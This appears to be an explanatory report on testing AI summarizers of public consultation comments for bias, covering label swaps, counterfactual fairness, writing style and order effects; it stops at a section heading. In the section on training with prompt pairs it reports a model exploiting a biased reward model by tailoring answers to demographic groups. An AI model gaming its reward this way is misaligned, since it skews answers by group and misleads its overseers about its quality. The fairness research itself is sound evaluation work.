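The UK government's Consult tool analyses responses to public consultations by counting themes instead of writing a summary. It finds common themes in the responses, officials edit the list, and a language model then labels each response by theme. Officials rely on the counts to see what people said, so a biased count could mislead them just as a biased summary could.

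Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a consultation on reforming health and disability benefits. The Incubator, the government team that built Consult, had 125 people review 87,738 answers to the consultation's 17 questions. In the main phase, one person checked each answer, and reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged 73% of the time.

For the evaluation's equality analysis, Incubator for AI grouped respondents by whether they considered themselves to have a health condition or disability. It then compared how often reviewers corrected the themes for each group, and how often an answer made a real point that no theme on the list covered.

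| Health condition or disability | Answers whose themes reviewers changed | Answers with a point outside the list |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 27.0% | 4.41% |
| No | 27.6% | 4.39% |
| Prefer not to say | 25.8% | 5.80% |

Incubator for AI found no evidence of bias by disability. The figures for "yes" and "no" are indeed almost identical.

This was a comparison between real groups rather than a swap test, which would have changed responses to see whether Consult treated them differently. Disabled and non-disabled people presumably wrote different things, and those differences could hide a bias. Suppose disabled respondents described the effects of the reform more concretely, which made their themes easier to spot, but the model gave less weight to responses that mentioned a disability. The two effects could cancel out and leave the error rates equal, and only a swap test would reveal the bias.

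Comparing real groups has the advantage of including differences in how people write and what they write about. If a tool struggled with the way some respondents express themselves, a test that only swaps labels would miss the problem because it leaves their words unchanged. A thorough check would use both methods.

The comparison also measures errors against a standard, the reviewers' judgment, while symmetry tests are meant to avoid needing one. The reviewers saw Consult's themes before making their own decisions and took a median of 19 seconds per answer, so they may have let some mistakes stand. If they shared a bias with the model, their corrections would not expose it. For answers from a separate website campaign, their agreement with Consult rose from between 0.42 and 0.46 in one phase of reviewing to about 0.86 in the next, on a scale from 0 to 1.

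The equality analysis also doesn't separate added themes from removed ones. Overall, reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so Consult's usual mistake was to miss something. But the correction rates for two groups could match even if Consult missed points in one group's answers and added unfounded ones to the other's.

People who preferred not to say were about a third more likely to raise a point outside the list of themes. Incubator for AI discounts this because the overall association is tiny (0.02 on a measure where 0.1 counts as small). But that measure describes the whole sample, and the wider confidence intervals suggest that this group was by far the smallest. Reading a sample of their answers would show whether the list lacked a theme that mattered to them.

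A proper swap test on this consultation would be awkward to design. The tester could add "I am disabled" to one copy of a response and "I am not disabled" to another. But the reform concerned disability benefits, so a respondent's disability is evidence about whom the reform would affect, and the respondent is part of the subject as well as the speaker.

### Swapping the gender of the person described

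In social care records, the person whose gender matters is usually the one being written about. A social worker describes an older person's needs, and someone else later uses a summary to help decide what care to provide. *Evaluating gender bias in Large Language Models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested whether such summaries depend on the person's gender. The texts were care notes, not value statements, but they were real, and the summaries could affect care decisions.

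The notes described 617 older people in London, 361 of them women. Llama 3, a model from Meta, rewrote each note for the other gender, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Rickman excluded notes where swapping the gender would change the situation described, such as those mentioning domestic violence or a mastectomy. Both versions also had to have the same number of sentences and the same number of words in each sentence, not counting words like "man" and "woman". Four models then summarized every version at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. The models were Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024, and BART and T5, both from 2019.

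Before looking at any summaries, Rickman tested three sentiment-scoring programs on the notes themselves. One gave different scores to notes that differed only in gender, so Rickman dropped it. Testers who score job titles or names could use the same check. The other two programs barely agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.09), so a result from only one of them would mean little.

Both programs rated Gemma's summaries as more positive for women than for men, by 0.007 and 0.042. The larger gap is half the difference that the same program found between the shortest summaries and those with no length limit (0.084). Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender differences in sentiment, themes or choice of words. The results for the 2019 models were small and mixed. T5's summaries were slightly more positive for men, while one program rated BART's as more positive for men and the other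 rated them as more positive for women.

The word counts suggest that Gemma favours men. It used more words about physical and mental health in the men's summaries and described their conditions more directly, while it more often played down women's needs. Leaving out or softening health problems makes a summary sound more positive, which could look like favouring women. But because care depends on need, it could also lead to less help. Rickman did not test whether care decisions would change.

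The sentiment result for street vendors is ambiguous for the same reason. Most of the commenters opposed the proposed rule, so a more positive summary might describe the writer more kindly or state the objection more weakly, and the score doesn't show which.

Llama 3 had corrected the spelling and punctuation in all the notes and then written the swapped versions. Summarizing text in a form it had produced may have made its summaries more consistent, so its clean result is less certain. Having a different model prepare the notes would have removed this doubt.

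### Exchanging Trump and Biden

*Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization* (Zhou and Tan, 2023) describes an earlier experiment that swapped politicians' names in news articles. The articles were from 2020 and 2021, and 157,648 of them mentioned Donald Trump but not Joe Biden, while 85,952 mentioned Biden but not Trump. The experiment exchanged the two names and also tried Barack Obama and George W. Bush as replacements. The four summarizers it tested predate today's chatbots. PreSumm was extractive, so it copied sentences from the article, while Pegasus, BART and ProphetNet were abstractive, so they wrote new ones.

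The abstractive summarizers named Trump less often than whoever replaced him in the same article. Using three replacements makes this more convincing, because a difference found with Biden alone could have been due to his name. The summaries also differed more when the article focused on the politician. Zhou and Tan report the direction and statistical significance of these differences but not their size, and with this many articles even a trivial difference can be significant.

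Before comparing the summaries, Zhou and Tan put the original name back into the second summary where that made sense, which is T′ in reverse. Otherwise, if the summary of an article about Trump named him twice, and the summary of the Biden version was identical except that it named Biden twice, a word-by-word comparison would find two differences even though the summarizer had treated the politicians alike. If the restored summary names Trump three times and the original summary names him twice, the summarizer has given the two men different prominence.

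Restoring a name doesn't always work. For example, if the Biden version produces "the former vice president", that phrase has no equivalent for Trump. Zhou and Tan counted such words separately and found that "Vice President" appeared more often with Biden's name than with the others in nearly all cases, even for articles from 2021, when he was president. The word "administration" appeared less often with Trump in the abstractive summaries, which they interpret as a more individualistic picture of him.

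At least some of this probably comes from outdated facts. The abstractive summarizers had learned to summarize from news published between 2007 and 2015. Biden was vice president for most of that time, and Trump had never held office. Calling Biden vice president in a summary of 2021 news is an error, but it isn't clearly a political bias. Zhou and Tan say they don't regard the summaries as anti-Trump, and they use "bias" only for significant differences in how the models represent the politicians.

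### Labels that can be removed and labels that can't

A speaker's name is often separate from what the speaker says, so a council worried about bias can delete names and job titles before summarizing. A label left out of the model's input can't affect the summary. If the street vendor effect is real, this would be a simple way to prevent most of it.

Removing every trace of the speaker is harder. Kim and colleagues had to do this before adding their own labels. They used software to find identifying details, one language model to remove them and another to check the result. The output still needed so much correction that people reviewed every comment, and some were dropped because they no longer made sense. People often make their identity part of their argument. If a resident writes, "I'm a nurse and I walk home at midnight past groups of teenagers", deleting her job removes the reason she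 is out so late. She probably mentioned it because she thought it relevant, though whether the council should give her experience extra weight is a separate question.

A subject's name usually can't be removed. If a comment reads "Sergeant Cole promised evening patrols and never sent them", the council needs the name to know whom to ask about it. Replacing it with another sergeant's name would make the comment accuse the wrong person. If the model has information about the people involved, such as that one of them retired last year, a different summary may also be justified, so the tester shouldn't necessarily want a gap of zero.

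Gender in the care notes falls between these cases. A tester could replace "Mrs Smith" with "the client" in many notes without losing much, but not in a note about a mastectomy.

Subject swaps are easier to interpret when the names are invented or very common, because the model's knowledge of a particular person is then less likely to affect the summary. This is one reason "Mrs Smith" works better than "Joe Biden". Using several replacement names reduces the risk that one odd name determines the result. It also helps to measure something that facts about the person shouldn't affect, such as whether the summary includes the complaint.

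Value statements are more often about a group than a named person. Replacing "teenagers" with "pensioners" in the curfew comments would change the argument, since hardly anyone thinks pensioners need a curfew. A fairer swap would keep the teenagers and change only which of two invented neighbourhoods they live in. If the model then summarizes complaints about Northside teenagers as fear of crime, and the same complaints about Southside teenagers as annoyance at noise, facts about the neighbourhoods can't justify the difference, because both places are invented.

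## How label swaps relate to counterfactual fairness

A label swap changes "Emily" to "Aisha" and leaves the comment unchanged. Counterfactual fairness requires that the summarizer would have treated Emily the same way if she had belonged to another group. An Emily who had grown up in another group might have written a different comment, so a summarizer can pass one test and fail the other.

### The causal definition

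Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, wrote the definition for programs that predict something about a person, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. The program is counterfactually fair if, for every output y and every other group a′,

P( Ŷₐ(U) = y | X = x, A = a ) = P( Ŷₐ′(U) = y | X = x, A = a )

- A is the person's group. They actually belong to a, and a′ is some other group.
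- X is everything else on record about them, and x is what their record contains. For a summarizer, this would include their comment.
- U stands for background factors that nothing else in the model causes, such as temperament.
- Ŷ is the program's output. Ŷₐ′(U) is the output it would have produced if the person had belonged to a′ and had the same background factors.
- The part after the vertical bar describes the actual person. It is the same on both sides, so the formula compares one person with herself and not with somebody similar.

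Computing the right-hand side requires a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others. An analyst first infers the probable value of U from x and a, then sets A to a′. The equations then give new values for everything that depends on A, including X, and the program runs on those values.

Kusner and colleagues give the example of car insurance. Members of one racial group prefer red cars, and so do aggressive drivers of every race, but only aggression causes accidents. An insurer that prices by colour overcharges that group without looking at anyone's race. Let A be 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, let U be aggression, and let the taste for red cars be X = A + U. The insurer can recover a driver's aggression as X − A, but only if it knows the driver's race.

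Deleting names and jobs before summarizing does not make a council's process counterfactually fair, because group membership may also have shaped the comment itself, as race shaped the choice of car in the example.

The definition is also stricter than requiring the average effect to be zero. Kusner and colleagues point out that a program could discriminate strongly against half of the people and strongly in favour of the other half, and the average effect would still be zero. A signed average over many label swaps can hide opposing biases in the same way.

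The drawback of this strictness is that nobody can fully check the causal model. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, even data from experiments, so no amount of evidence would settle exactly what Emily would have written if her life had been different.

### From people to words

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, replaced the alternative life with an edit to the text. They studied a classifier that estimates how likely an internet comment is to be toxic. It gave "Some people are gay" a score of 98% and "Some people are straight" a score of 2%. In their version, a classifier f is fair if

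|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x and every x′ in Φ(x)

where Φ(x) is the set of texts that result from exchanging one identity word in x for another, and ε is the difference that the tester will tolerate. This is the symmetry gap for a label swap, with the difference between two scores as the distance and no change to the output. Garg and colleagues call it counterfactual token fairness and say openly that it is narrower than the general idea.

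It is also much easier to use, since it needs a list of words and no causal model. But the list has to be complete. One of their remedies replaced every listed identity word with the same placeholder. For short non-toxic comments, this cut the average gap from 0.140 to zero for the 35 words on the list, but only from 0.091 to 0.090 for identity words outside it. A council that masks "wheelchair user" may similarly leave "I can't manage steps" in place.

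Some swaps also need more than one edit. Garg and colleagues give the pair "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", where changing only the first word produces an odd sentence. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) extends the method to texts with several identity words. It notes that researchers had mostly tested earlier methods on texts that were short or had only one such word, and had paid little attention to disability and religion.

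### A wheelchair user asks for a ramp

Suppose a council invites comments on refurbishing its library. One comment, signed "Dana, wheelchair user", reads "The library needs a ramp. The steps keep people out." A tester could remove or change the label. Kusner and colleagues' definition instead concerns what Dana would have written if she had never needed a wheelchair.

| Comparison | Actual text | Text to compare it with |
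|---|---|---|
| Label removed | Request for a ramp from "Dana, wheelchair user" | The same request from "Dana" |
| Label changed | Request for a ramp from "Dana, wheelchair user" | The same request from "Dana, cyclist" |
| Counterfactual fairness | Request for a ramp from "Dana, wheelchair user" | Whatever Dana would have written without a disability, perhaps a request for longer opening hours from "Dana, cyclist" |

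Suppose nobody else asks for a ramp. The summarizer mentions one in 70% of its summaries when the signature says "wheelchair user" and in 80% when it says "cyclist". If Dana had asked for longer opening hours, no summary would have mentioned a ramp. The differences, in percentage points, are

- total effect of Dana's disability: 70 − 0 = +70
- effect of the label alone: 70 − 80 = −10
- effect of the changed request: 80 − 0 = +80

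Most of the total effect comes from the summarizer correctly reflecting Dana's request for a ramp. But she also loses 10 points because of the label. The label swap measures this loss separately, which is useful because the loss can't be seen in the total effect, which has the opposite sign.

A summarizer that mentions the ramp 80% of the time under either signature passes the label swap. By the causal definition, though, it is very unfair, because Dana's disability changes how often the summary mentions the ramp by 80 percentage points. To be counterfactually fair, the summarizer would have to mention the ramp equally often whether or not she asked for one.

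That makes the original definition a poor standard for value summarization. A lender may well want to ignore differences that stem from group membership, especially if past discrimination caused them. But a council that wants to know what residents need can't ignore these differences, because people in different groups often need different things.

Kusner and colleagues also offer a version that separates fair causes from unfair ones. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where women tended to apply to courses with higher rejection rates. An analyst who considers the choice of course acceptable can hold it fixed and ask whether sex affected admission in any other way. Kusner and colleagues relate this to a controlled direct effect, which is the effect of one variable while others stay at chosen values. The label swap holds Dana's comment fixed in the same way. It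 therefore tests for a restricted kind of counterfactual fairness, in which any influence of her disability on what she wrote counts as fair.

That judgment could be wrong. Perhaps Dana wants a lift to the upper floor, but the council has refused one so often that she has stopped asking. Or perhaps she wrote two sentences because the online form works badly with her equipment, while other residents wrote two pages. A label swap keeps her comment fixed, so it can't detect disadvantages that affected her before she submitted it.

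### What Veitch and colleagues add about causes

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) connects the causal definition with edits to text. Let Z be something that should not influence a model's prediction, and let X(z) be the text that would have existed if Z had been z, with all else the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values z and z′. When Z is a protected attribute such as sex or race, counterfactual invariance is equivalent to counterfactual fairness.

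They divide a text by its causes and effects instead of by its words. If the text is a longer comment from Dana and the thing to predict is a good summary, the division might look like this:

- Her disability had no influence on some of it, such as a complaint about the heating.
- Her disability influenced some parts that don't matter for the summary, such as a remark that she came by adapted taxi.
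- Her disability influenced the request for a ramp, which does matter.

An invariant model can use only the parts of the input that Z did not influence. Veitch and colleagues note that it must exclude the rest even when that information would be useful in every setting. An invariant summarizer would therefore keep Dana's point about the heating and drop the one about the ramp. Veitch and colleagues leave it to the analyst to decide whether a dependence is spurious, and the dependence in Dana's case plainly isn't.

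They also examine what a tester can learn from ordinary data, without edited texts. This depends on whether the text causes what the model predicts or the other way round. Readers vote on whether a product review is helpful after reading it, so the text causes the votes. But a reviewer who has settled on two stars writes a review to match, so the rating causes the text.

If the rating causes the text, an invariant model's predictions must be unrelated to Z among reviews with the same true rating, a condition fairness researchers call equalized odds. If the text causes the votes, and Z is linked to them only through the text or a common cause, the predictions must be unrelated to Z overall, which is demographic parity. Veitch and colleagues trained classifiers on Amazon reviews with a penalty for violating one of these conditions, then swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews.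 Predictions changed less when the penalty matched the causal direction. When the rating caused the text, predictions changed more with the mismatched penalty than with no penalty.

Both conditions are necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance. The UK government's comparison of Consult's error rates for disabled and non-disabled respondents is a check of this general kind and has the same limit.

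### Identity in the way people write

A label swap also leaves the writer's style in place, so it can't detect any effects of how people write.

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) looked for such effects using real conversations. They used 8,011 chats between 1,396 people and various chatbots, from a dataset that records each person's age, gender, ethnicity and other details. They put each chat before the same questions on medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. The right answers did not depend on who was asking. Two models, Llama3 and Qwen3, then answered with yes, no or a salary.

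For each question, Kearney and colleagues tested whether the answers differed between groups of users. Both models were especially likely to answer Black users differently from white users, and women differently from men. In some of the five fields, they did so on more than half of the questions. Older users were less likely to be told to see a doctor about the same symptoms. Salary recommendations also differed, though by little more than $400 at most.

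These counts probably overstate how often the models would behave this way in ordinary use. Kearney and colleagues chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was most uncertain, where a small influence can change the answer. At their threshold for significance, about 5% of questions would also show a difference by chance.

The experiment also does not isolate style. The chats differed in topic as well as wording, many were about values or controversial subjects, and some users may have stated their identity outright. Almost all the Black users were from Africa, so differences attributed to ethnicity might reflect region. The experiment does show that models' answers change with something in people's own words that correlates with their identity, so a label swap is an incomplete test. But this evidence comes from short factual answers, and results may differ for summaries of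 value statements.

Style can also weaken the label swap. If a model has already inferred from the wording that a comment's author is elderly, a signature giving her real age adds little information, and one giving her age as twenty contradicts the rest of the text. In both cases, the measured gap could be smaller than the effect of age on the summary.

### Whether group membership can change on its own

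Some critics reject the idea of changing a person's group while leaving everything else the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) direct this criticism at causal diagrams in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, using Berkeley admissions as their example. The usual diagram has arrows from sex to choice of department, from sex to admission, and from department to admission. To separate the direct effect of sex on admission from its effect through department, an analyst must assume modularity, which means that each arrow is an independent mechanism that could change without disturbing the others.

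Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that there is no "sex on its own" for an analyst to change, because many of the supposed effects of being a woman, such as which subjects people expect her to study, are part of what being a woman means in a society. Without them, only a bodily feature would be left, no more significant than attached earlobes. Rejecting applicants for their earlobes would be irrational or mean, but it would lack what makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong.

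They extend the criticism to most interpretations of audit studies, in which researchers send employers matching applications under different names. Label swaps copy that design. Garg and colleagues cite a related argument by Kohler-Hausmann (2019) that if race is socially constructed, it may make no sense to imagine changing someone's race together with everything associated with it.

Kusner and colleagues defend the causal approach and think it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. In their view, "changing someone's race" is shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even if making all of them together is not. For example, randomizing the names on job applications changes how employers perceive an applicant's race. This view helps clarify what an experiment changes, but it doesn't fully answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who doubt that the specific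 changes can be separated from one another without changing what the category means.

Garg and colleagues reply more simply that they change identity words in a text, not anyone's identity. This reply works for label swaps because the tester has both files and can compare the summaries without imagining a Dana with a different identity.

However, the reply limits what a tester can conclude. A tester can report that the summarizer mentioned the ramp less often when the signature said "wheelchair user", but finding no such gap wouldn't show that the summarizer treats disabled people fairly, because disabled people differ from other residents in more than their signatures.

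The social meaning of a group also matters when the tester chooses the words. "Street vendor" suggests a low income and perhaps little formal education. One tester might treat these associations as incidental and look for a label without them. Another might say that they are much of what it means to be a street vendor, so removing them would remove what people are prejudiced against. Controls for income or education can't avoid this dispute, but paraphrase controls mostly do, because they discount only the effects of rewording, which hardly anyone would consider part of a social group.

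### When the summary should change

Garg and colleagues recognize that some swaps should change the output, and call these asymmetric counterfactuals. For example, a toxicity classifier should score "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" differently, because only the first is a common insult online.

Ignoring this asymmetry can make a classifier miss toxic comments. Garg and colleagues trained one classifier to give nearly equal scores to a comment and its swapped version, then tested it on toxic comments that mentioned an identity. It missed 83 that the original classifier had caught. One of the researchers judged 27 of these to be asymmetric, meaning they were toxic because of the group they named, which the new classifier had learned to disregard. It also caught 20 that the original had missed, none of them asymmetric.

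With value statements, asymmetry often arises because the speaker's reason is their own experience. Suppose the library installs a temporary ramp and Dana, a wheelchair user, writes, "The ramp is too steep." A cyclist could write the same sentence, but Dana has probably tried the ramp and knows what a safe slope feels like. Her complaint is better evidence, and the summary should probably say that it came from a wheelchair user. If space is short, it might also deserve priority over the cyclist's.

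Using a wheelchair doesn't make someone's request for the library to open on Sundays better or worse informed, so the summary should give it the same amount of space whether or not its author is identified as a wheelchair user.

Comments like the nurse's about walking home at midnight don't survive the swap at all, because the speaker's job is part of the argument.

A tester can sort the comments before running any swaps. For requests like Sunday opening, any difference between the summaries beyond the noise floor counts against the summarizer. For complaints like the steep ramp, treating the two signatures identically would lose information the council needs, so the tester writes down which changes would be justified, such as naming the speaker's experience, and which would not, such as a more dismissive tone.

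### Training on pairs of prompts

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this kind of sorting on a large scale. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a person is Black or white, or female or male. The prompts were ordinary chatbot requests, including health questions, rather than value statements to summarize.

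| Label | Pairs | What the model should do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Give the same substance and tone | Cooking instructions |
| Dependent | 379 | Use the demographic information | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either is acceptable | Advice before a blind date |

They used the pairs to study reinforcement learning, a standard training stage in which a model writes answers, a reward model trained on people's preferences scores them, and the model learns to write answers that score higher. Demir and colleagues started with a model of 4 billion parameters and first trained it on 10,000 prompts that mentioned no demographic groups. Ordinary reinforcement learning then made its answers more helpful overall but also widened the differences in quality between the two versions of invariant prompts.

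The reward model was part of the cause. It scored identical answers about 0.24 higher on average when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man. That difference alone would do little harm, because this training method only compares answers to the same prompt. But the reward model also scored answers slightly higher when the model had written them for the group in the prompt, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. The model could therefore raise its score by tailoring answers to a group even when the group was irrelevant.

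The remedy compares rewards across the pair. Let x and x′ be the two prompts, y and y′ the model's answers to them, and r(x, y) the reward for answer y to prompt x. The obvious approach is to penalize any difference between the average rewards for the two prompts. But rewards for different prompts have no common scale, much like marks from two examiners who were never told to agree. So Demir and colleagues use a rule τ that exchanges the demographic words in an answer, turning "She can call tomorrow" into "He can call tomorrow", and score both sets of answers under the same prompt. The penalty is

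½( E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))] )² + ½( E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))] )²

where E means the average over answers. The rule τ does the work of T′ in the symmetry gap. Answers that differ only in words like "she" and "he" incur no penalty, whereas an answer to the man that would have scored higher than the woman's own answer, once rewritten for her, does.

Of the methods they tried, this one received the best scores from the language models that judged the open-ended answers, and it kept most of the gain in helpfulness. It slowed the growth of bias but did not prevent it. When they also trained on dependent pairs, the gap in a separate test of yes-or-no decisions ended as large as under ordinary training.

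Matching average rewards is also a weaker requirement than matching content. Two summaries could earn the same reward even if one explains Dana's request as a matter of safety and the other as a matter of convenience. The two would give a council different impressions of how urgent the ramp is.

The results come from one small model with an unusual starting point, so they don't show how much ordinary training biases the large models that councils would use. The judges were also noisy. On invariant pairs, their agreement beyond chance averaged only 0.26, where 1 is perfect.

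All of this depends on the labels, which GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, assigned by following a policy that Demir and colleagues had developed with domain experts. A different policy would have sorted some pairs differently. In one of their examples, a person asks how to reach a long-term savings goal, and the person is white in one version and Black in the other. Demir and colleagues wanted the same advice for both, and objected to answers that brought up race without being asked. Someone else might think a Black saver would benefit from hearing about lenders and programs that serve Black communities.

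Demir and colleagues call their labels "contestable normative claims", and they plan to release the pairs without their scoring rubrics to avoid presenting their judgments as ground truth. A council faces the same choice with every label it tests. Officials who disagree about whether Dana's wheelchair makes her a better judge of a steep ramp will also disagree about whether a gap on that comment is bias, so the tester should report the results for disputed comments separately.

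## Changing the order of the statements

Order permutation is the least controversial of the four tests, because hardly anyone thinks a comment deserves extra weight for when it arrived, whereas officials may disagree about whether a wheelchair user's complaint about a ramp does. It also has the fewest confounds, since shuffling a file of separate comments changes neither their wording nor their authors.

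### Tweets grouped by dialect

Olabisi and Agrawal (2024), in *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*, ran an early test on 25 sets of 90 tweets, each set on one topic, such as the Grammy awards. A third of each set was in African-American English, a third in what the dataset calls Hispanic-aligned language and a third in White-aligned language. Each summarizer got every set four times, once with the dialects mixed and three times grouped by dialect, with a different group first each time.

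To score the summaries, Olabisi and Agrawal measured how similar they were to each group's tweets and subtracted the lowest similarity from the highest. They call the result the fairness gap, and a gap of 0 means that the summaries resembled all three groups' tweets equally. These are the gaps for the seven models that wrote their own sentences, with three of those models shown separately:

| | Mixed | White-aligned first | African-American first | Hispanic-aligned first |
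|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven models | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| BART | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Most of the models favoured whichever group came first. Scores for the quality of the text hardly changed, so a developer who checked only quality would have missed this bias. One such score, BERTScore, which compares the meanings of the words in two texts, averaged between 0.49 and 0.51 in all four orders.

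The fairness gap mixes the effect of order with any fixed difference between the groups. Claude's summaries were most similar to the White-aligned tweets and least similar to the African-American ones in every order, so order explains little of its gap of about 0.05. The gap could reflect bias, or the similarity measure may be matching standard English in the summary with standard English in the tweets. GPT-3.5 had its smallest gap when the African-American tweets came first, because being first raised their similarity to the summary enough to offset most of the difference.

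Comparing each group with itself removes the fixed difference. In the published scores, coming first instead of later raised a group's similarity by an average of 0.17 for BART, 0.055 for GPT-3.5 and only 0.005 for Claude 3 Opus.

Olabisi and Agrawal also found that summaries written by people favoured no position. But those people had read only the mixed order, in which the models favoured no position either. Nobody knows whether grouping would have swayed the people too.

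### Speaking order in the European Parliament

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* tested five newer models on 1,242 speeches from 50 debates in 2005 and 2006. Political speeches differ from survey answers, but they also state what people want and why. A separate model used each summary to reconstruct each speaker's issues, position, arguments and proposals. The BERTScore between this reconstruction and the actual speech measured how faithfully the summary represented that speaker. Three experts checked 30 of the reconstructions and judged 96% of them accurate.

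The analysis fitted a curve to these scores:

logit(μ) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x²

Here μ is the expected score and x is the speaker's place in the debate, from about 0 for the first speaker to 1 for the last. The logit, ln(μ/(1 − μ)), keeps predictions between 0 and 1. If β₁ is negative, scores fall after the start of the debate, and if β₂ is positive, the curve bends back up, which can give speakers in the middle the lowest scores.

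For Claude Sonnet 4, the published coefficients predict a score of 0.46 for the first speaker, 0.17 for a speaker halfway through and 0.22 for the last. Claude Haiku 4.5 also favoured early speakers. The two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favoured later speakers and left out many in the middle entirely. In the regression that included both speaking order and language, order had a consistently stronger effect.

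GPT-5 was the only model whose plotted scores showed no visible order bias. Its regression still had a small but statistically significant downward slope, with predicted scores of 0.50 at the start, 0.42 in the middle and 0.40 at the end.

The speeches stayed in their original order, so this was not a permutation test. Opening speakers in a parliament often present a proposal or speak for a party, so a good summary might reasonably give them more room. But all five models summarized the same debates, and the Claude models favoured the start while the two small models favoured the end, so at least some of the difference must come from the models.

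Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" had no significant effect on order bias. It also made GPT-5 less faithful overall, lowering the predicted score of the first speaker from 0.50 to 0.32.

### Three news articles in all six orders

Trying every order separates the effect of a statement's position from the effect of its content. Ma (2025) did this in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, using 120 news articles about abortion grouped into 40 sets of three. Each set had one article supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral, all of similar length. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized each set in all six possible orders, with instructions to represent all sides fairly.

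The summaries were closest to whichever article came first. Articles had higher BERTScores in first place than in second or third, by 0.028 to 0.038 for those supporting abortion rights, 0.027 to 0.028 for neutral ones and 0.021 to 0.024 for opposing ones. Scores in second and third place did not differ significantly. Position had a modest influence, explaining between 4% and 7% of the variation in scores. It had no significant effect on two other measures, one of shared wording and one of factual support.

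Ma thinks the model adopts the vocabulary and line of argument of the first article it reads. That would matter to a council summarizing comments on a curfew, because the first comment could determine whether the summary presents the curfew as a question of safety or freedom. But BERTScore can't distinguish borrowed framing from extra detail, and nobody read the summaries to check which it was.

The statistical test also treated all the summaries as unrelated, although each article appeared in six of them. A paired test, comparing each article with itself, would probably have detected smaller effects.

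Newer models seem less sensitive to position, at least when they answer questions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, hid the answer to a question in one of 20 documents and moved that document to five different places. In English, accuracy differed between the best and worst places by 6.8 percentage points for a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, and by 2.1 for GPT-5.2. With 500 questions per place, 2.1 points could easily be chance. Letting DeepSeek models reason at length before answering made their accuracy more even across the five places. But finding one fact is easier than dividing a page among a thousand comments, so these results don't show that GPT-5.2 would summarize evenly.

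### Average effects and unstable summaries

These experiments measure whether a position has an advantage on average. A council that reads one summary also needs to know whether that summary would have differed if the same comments had come in another order.

*Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (Liusie, Fathullah and Gales, 2024) defines the two properties separately for multiple-choice questions. Positional bias is the model's average preference for a position, such as A, across all orders of the answers. Permutation sensitivity is how much the model's probabilities for the answers change with the order. A model with no permutation sensitivity also has no positional bias, but removing positional bias can leave a model very sensitive. When Liusie and colleagues adjusted a 7-billion-parameter Llama model so that it favoured no position on average, its sensitivity on one set of reading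 questions fell only from 0.67 to 0.58, where 0 means that order makes no difference.

The same thing can happen with summaries. Take the ten curfew comments, six for and four against, and suppose the summarizer notices a reason only when the next comment in the file comes from the same side. (Count the first comment as coming after the last.) Over random shuffles, every position has the same 47% chance of getting its reason into the summary, so a graph of inclusion by position would be perfectly flat. But look at two particular files:

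| Order of the comments | Supporters' reasons included | Opponents' reasons included |
|---|---|---|
| Six supporters, then four opponents | 5 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
| Alternating, with two supporters at the end | 2 of 6 | 0 of 4 |

In the alternating file the opponents disappear, even though no position has any advantage on average.

This is why a flat curve is only partly reassuring. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found no consistent trend by position when two models summarized up to 1,000 public comments, but that result is about averages and doesn't show whether individual summaries are stable. BART's fairness gap of 0.01 on mixed tweets has the same limit, because it comes from similarity scores averaged over 25 sets.

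To measure instability, a tester can summarize the same comments in many orders, and also several times in each order, then calculate

order effect = average distance between summaries from different orders − average distance between summaries from the same order

The second term is the noise floor. Repeated runs on the same input are a suitable way to measure it here because shuffling doesn't change the wording, so no paraphrase control is needed. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) uses this kind of control with models that read both images and text, to separate the effect of order from chance changes in the answers. Ma describes no repeated runs, so it is unknown how much the six summaries of each set differed beyond chance.

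### When order puts a group at a disadvantage

A preference for early comments favours a group only if its comments tend to come early. Suppose a summary includes 90% of the reasons in the first three comments and 50% of the rest. If all six supporters of the curfew commented first, the summary includes on average 70% of their reasons and 50% of the opponents'. If the order is unrelated to people's side, it includes on average 62% of the reasons from each side.

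In real consultations, a response's position in the file is often related to the group its author belongs to. A campaign may get all its members to respond on the opening day. Paper letters, perhaps mostly from older residents, may be added later because someone has to type them up, as may comments that need translating. Even alphabetical order can put people from one ethnic background next to each other, since they may share surnames.

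A tester should therefore compare the order in which the council would really receive the comments with random shuffles. It also helps to run some shuffles that swap comments only within each side, so that the pattern of supporters and opponents stays the same. If the summaries still change, the model is sensitive to order in a way that the placement of each side's comments can't explain.

### Shuffling, averaging and summarizing in stages

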